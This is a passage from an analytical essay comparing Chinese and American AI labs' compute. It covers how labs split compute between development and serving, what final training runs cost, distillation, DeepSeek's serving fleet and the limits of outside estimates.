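Both rows include staff and other costs, so they don't show how Z.ai split its compute. They do suggest that development took a smaller share as Z.ai sold more, which also happened at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

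The shift probably continued in 2026. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told reporters in March that demand for computing had risen significantly since February and that the company was using more Chinese chips to meet it (Mo and Chen, 2026, *Zhipu accelerates pivot to domestic chips amid AI boom in China*). The 95 per cent figure predates that rise, so it is a poor guide to how Z.ai divides its compute now.

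DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance publish no comparable accounts, so the claim that Chinese labs put 80 or 90 per cent of their compute into development applies only to MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. Those two are small companies with modest revenue, and their split can't be assumed to hold for the other four. Together, the other four have far more compute, and ByteDance and Alibaba also run some of China's biggest consumer apps.

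### How much of development is the final run

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of development spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. None of the three companies publishes this figure.

For the two Chinese labs, Denain and Wu took a year of development spending from the share-offering documents and listed the models each company released in the year that began three months later. The delay allows for the time between paying for a model's training and releasing it. They then converted each model's training operations into money:

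cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

The example run of 4.8e24 FLOP from the first section would take about 5.4 million chip-hours on H800s at 25 per cent utilisation, which would cost $11 million at $2 per hour. Z.ai's final runs cost about $27 million, or 12.3 per cent of the $216 million that Denain and Wu count as its development compute. That amount would pay for two or three runs of the example's size. Because utilisation and prices are uncertain, the calculation was repeated 50,000 times with random values to get a range.

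Epoch AI used more direct evidence for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period. It estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $390 million, most of the approximately $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. The 9.6 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on Epoch AI's estimate of the size of one cluster.

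MiniMax's share also depends on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed so little about it that its estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 per cent, almost the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because the total still includes experiments for Hailuo, but it shows that the three companies' shares are similar.

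The spending totals may also be too low. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's development compute as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's table of company accounts gives $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. If the table is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the other three months, the yearly total was about $189 million and final runs took 17 per cent of it. Z.ai's total is $216 million for the year to June 2025, with $183 million of it in the second half. That would mean spending rose more than fivefold between the two halves, which is hard to believe when the company's annual research and development expenses grew by only 45 per cent. If Z.ai spent half as much in the first half as in the second, final runs' share of its total falls to about 10 per cent. Both corrections support the main finding that final runs are a small part of development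 compute, and they bring MiniMax and Z.ai closer to OpenAI.

None of these percentages is a share of operations. Labs tune a final run carefully to keep the chips busy, whereas experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on a final run at 35 per cent utilisation and $90 million on experiments at 15 per cent. The final run takes 10 per cent of the money, but

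(10 × 35) ÷ (10 × 35 + 90 × 15) = 21 per cent

of the operations. A lab can therefore double the final run's share of operations just by running its experiments less efficiently. The same problem affects the split between development and serving, since utilisation is lower when chips generate text for users.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A lab behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments. It can read their papers, hire their researchers, hear rumours, or find out that something is possible and concentrate on that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of reasoning models. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train and o1 perhaps ten times as much, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative.

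If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their development spending than they do at OpenAI. MiniMax fits this prediction if Hailuo's cost was near the middle of its estimated range, but Z.ai mostly doesn't. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

The test also has a weakness that data from more companies wouldn't fix. Copying can make the final training run cheaper as well as the experiments, for instance if the lab learns a more efficient design. If both cost half as much, their ratio stays the same even though the lab spends half as much overall.

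In absolute terms, OpenAI spent far more than the two Chinese labs on development other than final training runs. It spent about $4.5 billion in 2024. By Denain and Wu's totals, Z.ai spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million over roughly the following year, or about 1/24 and 1/40 as much. Both Chinese labs made useful models with far fewer experiments, but the figures don't show whether they needed fewer or would have run many more if they had had the chips. Their models were also weaker than OpenAI's, so their lower spending did not buy equivalent models.

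Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime. American labs can also copy from Chinese ones, which publish much more about their methods.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives followers a more direct way to save compute. The stronger model can immediately supply a worked solution to a hard problem that a lab's own model may need many attempts to solve in reinforcement learning. Distillation also spares the lab some of the experiments needed to learn how to produce such solutions.

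If a Chinese lab buys answers from Claude to train its own models, Anthropic's chips generate them and Anthropic records the cost as serving. The Chinese lab's own chip use doesn't include the compute that produced this training material. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers are likely to include rival labs training on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Even if such labs account for only a tenth of this, their spending would be large compared with the development budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai.

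How much compute distillation saves depends on what the new model has to be good at. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, skill at mathematics survived much better than knowledge of science:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
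| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model still solves most of the mathematics problems, but it scores only slightly above chance on the four-choice science questions. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might give a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, and much more for narrow ones. The broad saving is probably less than tenfold, because a lab still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings. American labs could also keep their best models for selected customers.

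Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of distilling from Claude. By March 2026 it had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. In September, according to The Business Times, it linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

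Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the exchanges reported in September were equally long, they would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens. This would be much more than anyone seems to need, since 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Distillation and architecture could both have contributed, because a lab can invent a better architecture and also train it on Claude's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to detect suspicious accounts because they can see the traffic on their own systems. But they can't see what a lab does with the answers, and they benefit if people think their rivals can only copy. The public evidence is limited. GLM-5 often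 identifies itself as Claude, according to tests by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, but Denain and Wu note that it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, distillation only partly explains how Chinese labs come close to American ones with less compute, because the Chinese labs also publish genuine innovations. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, saves computation by relating each token to only a selection of the earlier ones.

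The best evidence that distillation mattered may be the effect of the measures Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2026 to detect and block it. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that these measures had slowed both companies down, and one said that Moonshot had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The sources are anonymous, and Chinese labs may prefer to blame American safeguards for delays that have other causes. But Moonshot probably would not have looked for a replacement if it had been getting little from Claude's answers.

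If the safeguards hold, Chinese labs will have to generate more training data on their own chips, while the November rule makes it harder to rent chips abroad. Their development spending per released model should then rise, and the next accounts from MiniMax and Z.ai could show whether it does.

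## Whether lighter user demand frees compute for training

MiniMax and Z.ai put about 80 and 95 per cent of their 2025 compute spending into development, compared with 50 to 60 per cent at OpenAI and Anthropic. One possible reason is that Chinese labs have fewer users to serve and can use the spare chips for training. If so, comparisons of total compute exaggerate how far behind they are. The argument has four premises:

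1. A lab has a limited number of chips and can't quickly get more.
2. American labs use a large part of theirs to serve users.
3. Some Chinese labs use a much smaller part of theirs for this.
4. The same chips can do either job.

If all four are true, those Chinese labs can give a larger share of their compute to development than American labs do.

Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Debrief* that DeepSeek deliberately serves users with as few chips as possible, which "keeps the maximal amount of compute internal for research and development purposes". They don't claim that few people want to use DeepSeek's models.

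### How much a different split can change

If the premises hold, simple arithmetic shows how much the split could help:

development gap = total compute gap × US development share ÷ Chinese development share

Suppose an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for development. If the Chinese lab uses 80 per cent of its compute for development, the American lab has 6.25 times as much development compute (10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8). If the Chinese lab served no users and used all its compute for development, the American lab would still have 5 times as much.

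| US development share | Chinese development share | Development gap, if the total gap is 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 80% | 6.25 |
| 50% | 100% | 5 |
| 66% | 80% | 8.25 |
| 66% | 100% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 30% | 16.7 |

Lighter user demand can narrow a Chinese lab's gap in development compute by at most a factor of 1 divided by the American lab's development share, however large the gap in total compute is. If the American lab spends half its compute on development, the gap can at most halve. Anthropic kept at least 66 per cent for development in the first half of 2026, so the gap with it can shrink by at most a third. In the last row of the table, the Chinese lab spends a larger share of its compute on users than the American lab does, so the gap grows.

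The same calculation works with real budgets if the part-year figures for the two Chinese labs are scaled up to a full year. In 2025, OpenAI spent about 67 times as much as MiniMax on compute and about 42 times as much on development. It spent about 42 times as much as Z.ai on compute and about 22 times as much on development. Z.ai's accounts make its split look more favourable to development than it is, because its customers do much of the serving on their own chips.

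Tenfold is a generous assumption for most Chinese labs. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

If a lab raises the share of its compute it uses for development from 50 to 80 per cent, it gets 1.6 times as much development compute. The computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 1.6-fold increase takes about six months. The shift would be useful to a lab that is only about six months behind, but the lab can make it only once.

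### DeepSeek's serving fleet

The best evidence that a Chinese lab can serve users with few chips comes from DeepSeek, which described its serving system in early 2025. Over 24 hours at the end of February, its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, according to the copy of its post in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. At peak it used 278 servers, or 2,224 chips, and at night it moved some servers to research and training.

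Those chips processed 608 billion input tokens that day and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site. DeepSeek read 56 per cent of the input from a cache instead of computing it again. At $2 per chip-hour, running the chips that day cost $87,072, or about $32 million a year.

The serving formula from the first section provides a check on these numbers. R1 and V3 use 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek had to compute 434 billion tokens that day after subtracting the cached ones:

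2 × 37 billion × 434 billion = 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 10 per cent of what 1,814 H800s could do in a day at their peak 8-bit speed, a plausible utilisation for serving. The disclosure is therefore internally consistent, although nobody outside DeepSeek has audited it.

The share of DeepSeek's compute that went to serving depends on how many chips it had. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s. Serving would then have taken less than 4 per cent of all its chips, or 18 per cent of its H800s. But DeepSeek shared the 50,000 chips with High-Flyer, the investment firm of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which also used them for trading, so 4 per cent is probably too low. Even 18 per cent is far below OpenAI's share, so the third premise looks true of DeepSeek at that time.

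The serving fleet was still large compared with a final training run. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, and its serving fleet used as many in 64 days. At that rate, a year of serving would take as much chip time as five or six V3 training runs.

Moving chips to research at night freed much less computing power. On average, serving used about 410 fewer chips than at the peak. If DeepSeek gave all these chips to research, it gained about 3.6 million chip-hours a year, enough for one V3 run and part of another. Because the chips were available for only part of each day, they were better suited to small experiments and generating answers in reinforcement learning than to a training run that lasts weeks.

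The disclosure covers a single day in February 2025, and DeepSeek has since become much busier. Tech Buzz China estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that the company was processing 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day for businesses and developers in mid-2026. That is 4 to 13 times the total for the disclosed day, and it leaves out the free chat service, which the earlier figure appears to include. Newer models need less computing per token, so the number of chips serving users has probably grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

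A leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors gives a rough idea of the newer fleet. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the comments as "widely attributed" to him, so they may not be exact. According to Tech Buzz China, he mentioned an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Depending on the chip model, those equal 8,000 to 13,000 H100s by peak speed, or four to seven times the average serving fleet of February 2025. Tech Buzz China calculates that they could handle DeepSeek's current demand and much of its post-training.

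### Letting other companies do the serving

DeepSeek can use fewer chips to serve users partly because anyone can download and run its models. When a US cloud company runs DeepSeek's R1 for customers, it pays for the chips and electricity, and it can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, which DeepSeek can't. Mint made this point in a 2025 article about Chinese labs' "devotion to open-source releases".

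Zhou and colleagues found that use of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models on other companies' servers grew nearly 20-fold between R1's release in January 2025 and that July, while the share of tokens that DeepSeek processed itself fell every month. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. By mid-2026, according to Tech Buzz China, OpenRouter was sending about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models, more than DeepSeek's entire service had processed on one day in February 2025. DeepSeek itself handles some of these requests, so not all of them save it computing power.

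*China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a page by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Chinese models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter at about 61 per cent, up from about 2 per cent. The figure shows that many developers want Chinese models, and that Chinese labs don't have to serve all of those developers. Chinese models don't necessarily have most of the world's users, though. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter, and the same is presumably true of ChatGPT.

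Outsiders also do some development work for free. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US congressional commission on China (USCC), counts more than 100,000 models that people have built from Alibaba's Qwen family and shared on Hugging Face. The commission describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. Alibaba can learn from these experiments without paying for the chips. But most of these models are small adaptations of finished ones, so they save little of the compute needed to train a new flagship.

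A lab that leaves serving to others loses the revenue from it. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) noted that American companies earn far more directly from the use of their models because they mostly keep them closed. Some Chinese labs may decide that the freed compute isn't worth the lost revenue. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. A lab that keeps its models closed has to find the chips to serve its users itself.

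### Cheaper tokens

Chinese labs have also reduced the computing needed for each token. Chan lists several methods:

- Most large Chinese models use the mixture-of-experts design.
- Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention.
- Moonshot has a hybrid design that uses much less compute and memory when texts run to a million tokens.
- Several labs store parameters as shorter numbers, and Moonshot built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to work with 4-bit ones.

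Shorter numbers help because the chip has less to fetch from memory for each token. With the example model from the first section, going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts an H100's fetching time from 24 milliseconds to 6. Some research has found that models perform worse at such low precision.

These savings narrow the gap only if American labs don't make them too. Chan notes that American labs and chipmakers are also moving to 4-bit numbers. He thinks efficiency is more central to research in China because Chinese labs have no alternative, which is plausible. But American labs publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude or GPT uses more computing power per token than a Chinese model of similar quality.

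Having few users also makes a mixture-of-experts model less efficient, according to *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) by the German AI company Aleph Alpha. When an ordinary model serves 100 users together, they all share each fetch of its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each user's token goes to different blocks of parameters, called experts, so the chips have to fetch more parameters as more users join, and each expert's parameters serve only some of those users.

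Moonshot's Kimi K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. If it chose them at random, the share of experts needed for *n* users at once would be

1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ

For one user this is 1.8 per cent, and for 100 users it is 83 per cent. With 100 users, the fetching per user is still nearly half what it is with one. It takes about 5,600 simultaneous users to reduce it to a hundredth of the single-user amount. The true numbers are somewhat different because experts aren't chosen at random and all tokens share some parameters.

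A lab that loses half its users can't free half its serving chips, because it needs a minimum number of chips to hold the model and keep the batches reasonably full. This hardly matters for DeepSeek, which processes trillions of tokens a day, but it would matter for a small lab with a very large model.

### Low demand and unmet demand

The argument assumes that Chinese labs serve less because demand is lower, but a lab could also serve less because it doesn't have enough chips to meet demand. A lab with low demand can move chips to training without users noticing, while a lab that is short of chips would have to slow its service or turn users away. The two cases can look identical in a company's accounts, since both produce a high development share.

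DeepSeek in 2025 was mostly the second case. Users of its own service waited many seconds for the first word of an answer. Microsoft's Azure cloud charged 2.5 times as much for the same model but started answering 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek's service could also use only 64,000 tokens of a conversation at a time, while other hosts offered more than two and a half times that for the same price.

The long waits came from packing many users' requests into each batch, which saves chips but slows responses for everyone. Zhou and colleagues call this "an active decision by DeepSeek", because the company cares more about research than about its users' experience. Visits to DeepSeek's website fell in the months after R1's release while use of the same models on faster services rose, so the drop reflects users moving elsewhere rather than less demand for the models.

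Moonshot seems to have had less choice. A few days after releasing its model in July 2025, the company admitted that "Kimi K2 is SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". A year later, after releasing Kimi K3, it came close to its server limit and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* (Bajarin, 2026). Turning away paying customers suggests that it had no spare chips.

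Some labs have also held back products. According to Mint, The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid performance problems like Moonshot's. AI Proem's *Part II*, a newsletter article on the business of Chinese AI, repeats an off-the-record explanation that ByteDance had not opened its models to outside developers because its inference capacity was already strained. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with ByteDance's ownership of some of China's most popular apps.

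The clearest evidence against the argument comes from Alibaba. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, its researcher Lin Junyang complained that American labs were putting huge resources into next-generation research, while in China meeting daily demand "already takes up the vast majority of our compute", in the translation quoted by eWeek. He may have meant Alibaba or Chinese labs in general, and he gave no percentage. If serving took 70 per cent of Alibaba's compute, 30 per cent would be left for development, as in the last row of the table above, where a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a nearly seventeenfold gap in development compute.

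Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, made a similar point at the same event. He was more optimistic than Lin about China's chances but thought it needed to shift resources from deployment to basic research. Neither man's account fits the idea that big Chinese companies have spare compute because few people use their models.

It also matters what demand is being compared with. ChinaTalk puts Chinese companies' use of AI models in their own software at about 40 per cent of the American level, which sounds like light demand. But the US has about seven times as much compute as China, by Epoch AI's estimate from customs records. Per chip, Chinese demand of this kind would then be almost three times as heavy as American demand:

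0.40 ÷ (1/7) = 2.8

The 40 per cent figure is a guess based on very little data, and Chinese companies often use smaller models that need less computing per token. Still, demand in China would have to be below about 15 per cent of the American level for Chinese labs to have less user demand per chip than American labs, and no estimate is that low.

American labs have unmet demand too. Zhou and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had slowed by 40 per cent since its launch, to about 45 tokens per second, because the company was fitting more users into each batch. DeepSeek's service ran at about 25 tokens per second. Labs in either country can prioritize development over serving users, as Anthropic did again in 2026, so this advantage isn't specific to Chinese labs.

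### Chips that serve better than they train

The fourth premise, that the same chips can be used for either training or serving, is only partly true in China. American labs mostly use chips that are good at both, but many of the chips in China, including the H20 and most of Huawei's Ascends, are much better at serving than at training.

Tech Buzz China estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip matches three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips for serving users and eight to ten for training a frontier model. By these ratios, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips are equivalent to about 4,000 GB300s for serving and 1,600 to 2,000 for training, so moving them from serving to training would at least halve the number of GB300s they can replace.

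This weakens the formula's result. Take a Chinese lab with 100 units of compute that uses 50 for development and 50 for serving, and an American lab with 1,000 units that also divides them equally. The Chinese lab now moves 30 units from serving to training. If its serving chips are as good at training, it has 80 units for development and the gap falls from 10 times to 6.25. If they lose 50 to 60 per cent of their value, the lab gains only 12 to 15 units:

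500 ÷ 65 = 7.7

500 ÷ 62 = 8.1

The lab may not be able to use all of those units in one run. Tech Buzz China found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across chips from several makers. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* makes the same objection to Jensen Huang's suggestion that China can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

On the other hand, labs that already use separate chips for the two jobs don't need light demand to protect their training. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) offers a best guess that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models, meaning the first long pass over existing text. One exception is GLM-Image, an image generator that Z.ai trained entirely on Chinese chips. If a lab serves its users on Ascends and keeps its Nvidia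 chips for training, a doubling of demand lengthens the queues on the Ascends but has little effect on the next model. The lab can have a low development share overall and still use nearly all its best chips for training.

Reinforcement learning falls in between, and a lab with spare Ascends or H20s can use them to generate answers for it. Lighter demand should therefore help a Chinese lab more with improving an existing model than with pre-training the next one. DeepSeek's V4-Flash is a possible example. According to Tech Buzz China, the July 2026 version kept the size and design of the April preview but did much better after additional post-training. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed which chips it used for that post-training.

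### Serving brings in money

The formula counts serving only as a loss for development and leaves out the revenue it brings in. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving brought in about $1.67, which helped pay for the next year's chips. Moving $1 billion from serving to training would have given Anthropic more development compute that year but, if that ratio held, about $1.67 billion less revenue. Zhou and colleagues mention one of Anthropic's deals for more compute, which covers over half a million of Amazon's Trainium chips.

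DeepSeek earns very little by comparison. Its revenue had reached $70 million as of July 2026, ten times as much as in 2025, according to a headline in The Information's *Deepseek*. If that means it earned about $7 million in 2025, renting its February 2025 serving fleet for a full year would have cost more than four times that. DeepSeek's post advertised a profit margin of up to 545 per cent on serving, but that figure was theoretical.

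A lab without much revenue needs investors to pay for its chips. Moonshot's investors were willing to, and put $3.5 billion into its latest round, according to Tech Buzz China. But investors can change their minds. Labs such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise more money, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. "Stalling out is an existential risk," Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar told the paper. A lab that gives its users less compute so it can train faster is relying on its next model to persuade investors to keep funding it.

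This objection is weaker in China than in the United States. An American lab can turn extra revenue into more chips, though it may have to wait a year or more for them. A Chinese lab often can't buy the chips it wants at any price, so it gives up less future compute when it turns customers away. That may be one reason DeepSeek's strategy makes sense for it but would be a bad idea for OpenAI.

### What a smaller total hurts first

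Lennart Heim of RAND has a different explanation of how Chinese labs keep up. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he assumes that China and the United States divide their compute among similar activities. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many units or try many designs. A country with less compute can likewise train a few competitive models, because even in the United States a frontier model takes only a fraction of the total. It will have fewer leading labs, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

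A rough calculation supports him. Tech Buzz China estimates that pre-training Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used 35 trillion tokens. A lab with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could do that in a week, using 2 per cent of its annual capacity. A lab with ten times as many chips would use 0.2 per cent. Both shares are small, so the smaller lab can train the same model despite having a tenth of the compute. But if each lab gives half its chips to serving, the larger one can answer ten times as many requests.

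A final training run takes so little of a Chinese lab's compute that the lab doesn't have to serve fewer users than an American one to find the chips for it. Chips freed by lighter user demand would matter more for the experiments before the run, which take most of the compute used for development.

Reports from 2025 fit Heim's account well. Mint wrote that the best-funded Chinese labs were still starting training runs of about the same size as Western ones, while their users were increasingly facing slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections. Zhou and colleagues also thought export controls had hurt China's ability to serve models much more than its ability to train them.

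In November 2026, however, Tencent announced that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba's forecast is what Heim would predict. Tencent's delay fits less well, because a company that could easily move chips from serving to training should be able to keep its next model on schedule. Tencent probably can't move them easily, because the November rule limits access to large clusters of the newest chips abroad, and the chips that serve its users in China are poor substitutes.

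Heim expected the controls to affect training more as runs grew. He estimated that a Chinese lab would need about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. That is about 70 per cent of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and far more than DeepSeek could free by turning away all its users.

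## Why these comparisons are hard to verify

To work out how much compute a lab puts into development, an outsider has to multiply four numbers:

development compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of chips at work × share of that work that is development

These estimates multiply four quantities that labs rarely publish. If each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about four (2 to the power of √4). By comparison, a lab that raises the share of its computing power spent on development from 50 to 80 per cent increases its development computing power by a factor of only 1.6. Unless the lab publishes accounts, an outsider could easily miss a shift of that size, or see one that never happened.

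### What counts as an H100

Nvidia's H100 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, but newer chips process them faster. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, for instance, reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, according to Epoch AI. The same chips can therefore count as very different numbers of H100s, depending on whether they are compared at 4 or 8 bits. The last column uses the forecast size of the cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle.

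| Method | One Ascend 950PR | One B300 | 250,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 0.5 | 2.4 | 590,000 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 890,000 |
| Fastest speed at any bit length | 1.0 | 7.1 | 1.8 million |

The bottom row exaggerates how much training the chips can do, since labs still use longer numbers for most training. Totals in petaflops, such as the Chinese government's, are ambiguous unless the source states the bit length, because the total depends on it.

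Ignoring memory makes the biggest difference for the H20. China's 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) to ChinaTalk's total, but counting by memory speed gives eight times as many:

1.5 million × 4,000 ÷ 3,350 = 1.8 million H100s

With that one change, ChinaTalk's total for China would rise from 2.8 to 4.4 million.

Peak speed also leaves out cables and software. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips, 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, is wide mainly because nobody is sure how to convert Huawei's chips to H100e. SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ranking rates companies that rent out AI chips, but ChinaTalk notes that it doesn't include Huawei's hardware yet.

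### Idle chips and other people's chips

The share of chips in use can change quickly. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* reports that many companies that had rushed to develop large models in 2023 had stopped training new ones by 2024, while demand from users was still too low to occupy the freed chips. It also mentions "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips, which would make official counts of large clusters unreliable. By November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba were complaining of shortages. Estimates of the share in use range from 20 per cent, in ChinaTalk's calculation for China, to 80 per cent, the top of Epoch AI's range for the world, so an estimate of the total computing power in use can differ by a factor of four depending on which figure is chosen.

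ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract broken chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study which found that one American computing centre replaced only about 0.45 per cent of its A100s and H100s per year. Even at several times that rate, broken chips would be a much smaller source of error than the others.

Estimates of Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute can rise from about 5 to 14 per cent when they count the chips those companies use instead of the chips they own. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. This is one reason the top of King's range for rented chips is 13 times the bottom. For smuggled chips, the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

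### Training and serving on the same chips

Even an exact count of a lab's chips wouldn't show how it divides them between training and serving users. In early 2025, DeepSeek switched servers between serving users and research every day, so the split changed with the time of day. At the daily peak, 23 per cent more chips were serving users than on average.

Reinforcement learning causes a bigger error, because the model generates text for its own training. If a lab uses 40 per cent of its chips to serve users, 30 per cent for reinforcement learning and 30 per cent for other development, its development share is 60 per cent. But generation took 63 to 87 per cent of the time in the reinforcement learning runs that Moonshot and Tsinghua measured. At those rates, 19 to 26 per cent of the lab's chips would be running inference for training. An observer who counted all inference as serving users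 would put the lab's development share at 34 to 41 per cent.

### The DeepSeek-V3 check

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, contains enough numbers for a check. It gives 2.788 million H800-hours, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the training formula,

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chip-hours come to 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip averaged

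3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.0 × 10¹⁰) = 330 trillion FLOP per second

That is 33 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and within the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume for this kind of training. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was about 17 per cent, which is also plausible.

The check would catch a large understatement of chip-hours but not a moderate one. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the hours, its chips would have had to run at over three times their peak speed. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk adds 50 per cent to DeepSeek's hours in his own estimate. The resulting 4.2 million hours would mean a utilisation of 22 per cent, which is as believable as the utilisation implied by DeepSeek's reported hours. The check also relies on the number of tokens DeepSeek reported.

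DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour and got $5.576 million. It stated in the report that this figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the whole cost of developing the model. The fear that AI would need far fewer chips than expected helped wipe nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value on 27 January 2025.

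Those exclusions are large, since final training runs accounted for between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of development spending at the three labs that Denain and Wu examined. If V3 was similar, the compute to develop it cost $25 million to $58 million, including failed runs. Salaries and data would add to that. The $5.6 million also assumes that the chips were rented. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for the run, and buying that many at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million.

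The chip-hours are also little help in estimating how many chips DeepSeek had. The run would take 57 days on 2,048 chips and a little over two days on the 50,000 that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek could use, and DeepSeek could have reported the same number of chip-hours in either case.

DeepSeek has published less that outsiders can check since then. In *Nature* in September 2025, it reported that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, using 512 H800s. That figure again covers only one stage and excludes the cost of V3 itself. DeepSeek's V4 report lists 49 billion active parameters for the larger version and more than 32 trillion training tokens, which implies about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, nearly three times as much as V3. But the report doesn't include total chip-hours, so outsiders can't calculate the utilisation or the cost.

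### What a good model shows about compute

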